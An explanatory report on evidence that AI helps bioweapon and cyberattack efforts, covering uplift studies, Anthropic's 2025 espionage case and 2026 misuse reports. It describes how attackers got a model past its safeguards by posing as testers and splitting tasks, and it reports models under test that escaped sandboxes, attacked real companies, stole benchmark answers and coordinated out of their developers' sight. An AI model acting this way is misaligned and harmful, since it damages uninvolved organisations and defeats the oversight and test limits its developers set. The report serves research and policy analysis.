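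### Does AI mainly help novices or people with skills?

On the other dispute, Bengio and colleagues cite only a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson, which compares amateurs, disgruntled researchers and governments as sources of risk. The paper also predates the models in question.

Skilled people probably gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and might have caught the bad advice that many novices in the laboratory trial acted on. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a clearer effect in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although their best plans were not fully workable.

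How dangerous these gains are depends on people's chances of success without AI and on how many people there are. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, and a skilled team's from 20% to 25%. The novice's chance has quadrupled, but AI would have to help about 170 novices to add as much risk as it does by helping one skilled team. Someone who worries mainly about novices must believe that many would try, or that AI will soon raise their chances far more.

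*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI would make it easier for less-skilled people and states to develop one.

The few known cases involve more capable users. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases from the previous months in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that states of concern were linked to substantial research with both peaceful and military uses and were routinely evading its access controls,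 but not as evidence that an AI-assisted attack was imminent. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models.

Weber assumes an intention that Anthropic considered hard to establish. The cases also can't show how common each kind of user is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones for *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and a novice asking basic questions would rarely qualify. But they do show that a debate only about novices would leave out some of the people most able to use AI's help.

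### Why better evidence is scarce

The most informative experiment would test whether people with AI can make a real weapon, but nobody can run it ethically or legally. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria or making the harmless virus in Active Site's trial. Someone then has to judge how closely the proxy resembles the dangerous task, and proxies usually leave out stages such as obtaining materials without attracting attention. Studies of experts are even harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

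Some of the evidence is also secret. Governments classify much of what they know, especially about other states' use of AI, and companies withhold some test results. Before the laboratory trial, the Frontier Model Forum said that a board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings and decide whether and when to release them. The board approved publication of a largely reassuring result. It might have hesitated to publish an alarming one, so the published studies may make AI look less helpful to weapon makers than the unpublished ones would.

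## Records of AI use in real cyberattacks

Most evidence of how attackers use AI to break into computer systems comes from threat intelligence, meaning reports by companies and government agencies on the attacks they have seen.

### The cyberattack chain

Security specialists call the stages of an attack the cyberattack chain. Attackers first choose a target and gather information about it. They look for a weakness, such as a software flaw or an employee who can be tricked into revealing a password, and prepare tools to exploit it. Once inside, they move from machine to machine, gain control of more accounts and set up a way to get back in. Then they steal data, lock it up for ransom or destroy it.

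Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI can help at several of these stages, most of all with finding software flaws and writing malicious code. They also describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs to get new code that helps it evade antivirus software. An AI company can disrupt such malware by suspending the attacker's account, and in early 2026 the models were too large for attackers to build into the malware.

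Help with one stage is of little use to an attacker who can't manage the others, so how much AI helps such an attacker depends largely on how many stages it can handle.

### What attackers did with AI up to 2025

The known uses of AI in cyberattacks were modest as of January 2025. State-linked groups had used it to translate technical papers, study published software flaws, research satellite communications, write and debug scripts, and make malware harder to detect. The International AI Safety Report said that no published system had yet broken into a real network on its own. A well-funded state group could have done all of this work without AI, so AI probably helped mainly by saving time.

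A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that underground marketplaces were selling ready-made AI hacking tools and AI-generated ransomware, which lowered the skill an attacker needed. They also cited an intrusion in which the attackers used AI to automate 80–90% of the effort, according to the AI's developer.

That developer was Anthropic, whose *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

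The attackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude surveyed networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It did most of this with ordinary open-source security tools.

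People chose the targets. They also had to approve the move from surveying a system to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic based the 80–90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and did not publish a calculation. The figure describes how the group divided the work, but it is a poor measure of how much the attack depended on people. Choosing a target takes minutes, but the rest of the attack depends on it. People also had to check Claude's results, which were exaggerated and sometimes made up. They included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

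### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Their most practical complaint, which heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* attributed to Kevin Beaumont, was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has reached them. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt". The Stack quoted a specialist known as djnn, who pointed out that outsiders could verify very little of the account.

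Others doubted that the AI had been that useful. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun worked for a competitor, though Anthropic also had an interest in the story.

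None of these critics showed that the intrusions had not happened, and Anthropic itself had acknowledged the human approvals, the ordinary tools and the invented results. Some outside evidence also supported the general picture. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had reported a month earlier, citing technical traces, that a group believed to be linked to China was using language models in its attacks. The 80–90% figure, however, still has no source other than Anthropic.

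Anthropic does not appear to have answered the critics directly, but its September 2026 report on misuse includes indicators of compromise for several newer cases, so defenders can check those cases themselves.

### Why rising attack counts don't prove that AI caused the rise

Bengio and colleagues cover the wider effect of AI in a table that shows the trend in each type of threat separately from AI's likely role in that trend.

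| Type of threat | Trend, 2024 to 2025 | AI's likely part |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | Increase | Limited, and probably secondary to other factors |
| Development of attack tools | Increase | Appears to have contributed, but probably secondary to other factors |

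Bengio and colleagues make their strongest claim about AI's role in the increase in phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money. They argue that AI is clearly capable of the work, and they cite several sources reporting that attackers use it for phishing. These are good reasons to think AI contributed to the increase, but they don't establish how much of it AI caused. Phishing also falls outside the scope of the edition's section on cyberattacks and is included only for comparison. For the two kinds of threat closest to hacking in the ordinary sense, they think other factors probably mattered more than AI.

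One source in the table reports that attacks on people's accounts and identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. The recorded number would have risen by the same amount if the true number of attacks had stayed the same but security companies had gone from detecting 50% of them to detecting 66%.

Even a real increase could have other causes, such as more victims paying ransoms. When investigators find that an attacker used AI, they still don't know whether the attack would have happened without it. Researchers running an uplift study can use a comparison group to answer that question, but threat intelligence doesn't have one. Bengio and colleagues think some data thieves would have been unlikely to attack without AI, but the overall effect could still be small if there were few such people.

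Company data have the same limitation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users stood out less by their technical skill than by how they organised AI to do the work. The analysis describes the attackers Anthropic caught, but it can't show how common such attackers are, because better detection would produce more bans even if misuse stayed constant.

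Because of these difficulties, Bengio and colleagues left AI's overall effect uncertain, which is not evidence that the effect is small. They concluded that AI was making attacks faster and larger, mostly by speeding up existing methods rather than creating new kinds of attack.

### Break-ins by models under test

The February 2026 edition also stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack in the real world, in which AI carries out every stage without human help. It explained that models could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. The statement that no such attack had been reported was out of date within six months.

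On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several of its credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

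OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with their tendency to refuse such work reduced and the usual misuse filters off. The test environment had no direct internet access. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, they broke in and took the answers from its database. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers later found that the models had also used an internal message board to help each other, without the company's knowledge.

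This meets the definition of an end-to-end attack. People had given the models a hacking test, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face or approved their steps. In that respect, the models had more autonomy than Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. The evidence is also better, because the victim and the developer each described the intrusion.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided it, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

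In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised that the company was real but kept going. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

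Other developers reported similar events. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. In September, the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google's models had done the same. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

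No malicious user directed any of these attacks, so they are not evidence that criminals can do the same. The testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users face, and Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI's models also used a great deal of computing power to escape. But the incidents show that by mid-2026 the best models could carry out the long sequences of steps that Bengio and colleagues had considered unreliable.

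They also show that little can be inferred from an absence of reports. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and took place in January 2026, the month before the edition appeared. The statement that nobody had reported such an attack was still accurate. But the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact about the earlier incidents had not noticed the break-ins, and without the search they might never have learned of them.

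### Criminal and state attacks in 2026

The best evidence of deliberate misuse in 2026 is in the Anthropic report that disclosed the five biological cases. The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The attackers took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. In July, Microsoft had described the group's method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi, which supports part of Anthropic's account.

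Criminals used AI in much the same way. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied sign-in tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another case, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

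Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The activist's case fits this fairly well, because one person seems to have done what might once have taken a team. Other cases fit less well. Midnight Blizzard was experienced long before it had AI. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates, but one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. These cases, like the biological ones, are a selection, so they can't show how much a typical attacker gains from AI.

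In all of these operations, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen, so none was an end-to-end attack by the strict definition. But criminals and spies will usually want to choose their victims, however capable AI becomes, because they are after something in particular. A better measure of the danger is how much skilled human work it takes to attack each victim, and in these cases it was falling.

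### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The 2026 cases provide some evidence on each of Bengio's two conditions for AI to favour attackers: automation that defences don't match, and better access to AI.

The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it passed. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which the attackers then have to replace. If replacing a tool takes an hour and the new detection rule takes a day to reach customers, the rule is nearly useless. Defences that look for suspicious behaviour, such as a sudden bulk copy of a database, should work better, because rewriting the malware doesn't change what the attacker is trying to do.

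Defenders can use the same skills. Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and SQLite's developers fixed it. Researchers have suggested using AI to rewrite large bodies of old code more securely. Hugging Face detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. Defenders also have an advantage because they can search their software for flaws before releasing it.

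But defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. Organisations must test a repair before installing it, so that it doesn't break something else, and this can take weeks. Bengio gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that continued to expose systems for weeks after a repair was available. Much of the software now in use was written before AI could check it. Even if AI finds flaws equally fast for both sides, attackers may have an advantage for some years while defenders work through the old code. Power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure are especially slow to change their systems, and for good reason.

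Access is hardest to control with open-weight models, because no company can close an attacker's account. Bengio and colleagues consider this a serious limit on what developers' safeguards can achieve. But open models also help defenders, and Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the July attack.

Companies can decide who uses their strongest closed models. An OpenAI programme gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to it after the break-in. Some evidence suggests that restrictions help. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. A Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed. Less capable models are easier to get. Several of the attackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which gave them free computing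 power and made their activity look like someone else's.

Governments have begun to take an interest in these decisions. After Meta's disclosure, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns about how the company contains its models and who authorises weaker safeguards during tests. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but, according to the Center for AI Safety, is not publishing it. Outsiders therefore can't learn from the framework how dangerous a model's hacking ability would have to be before the government tried to limit access to the model.
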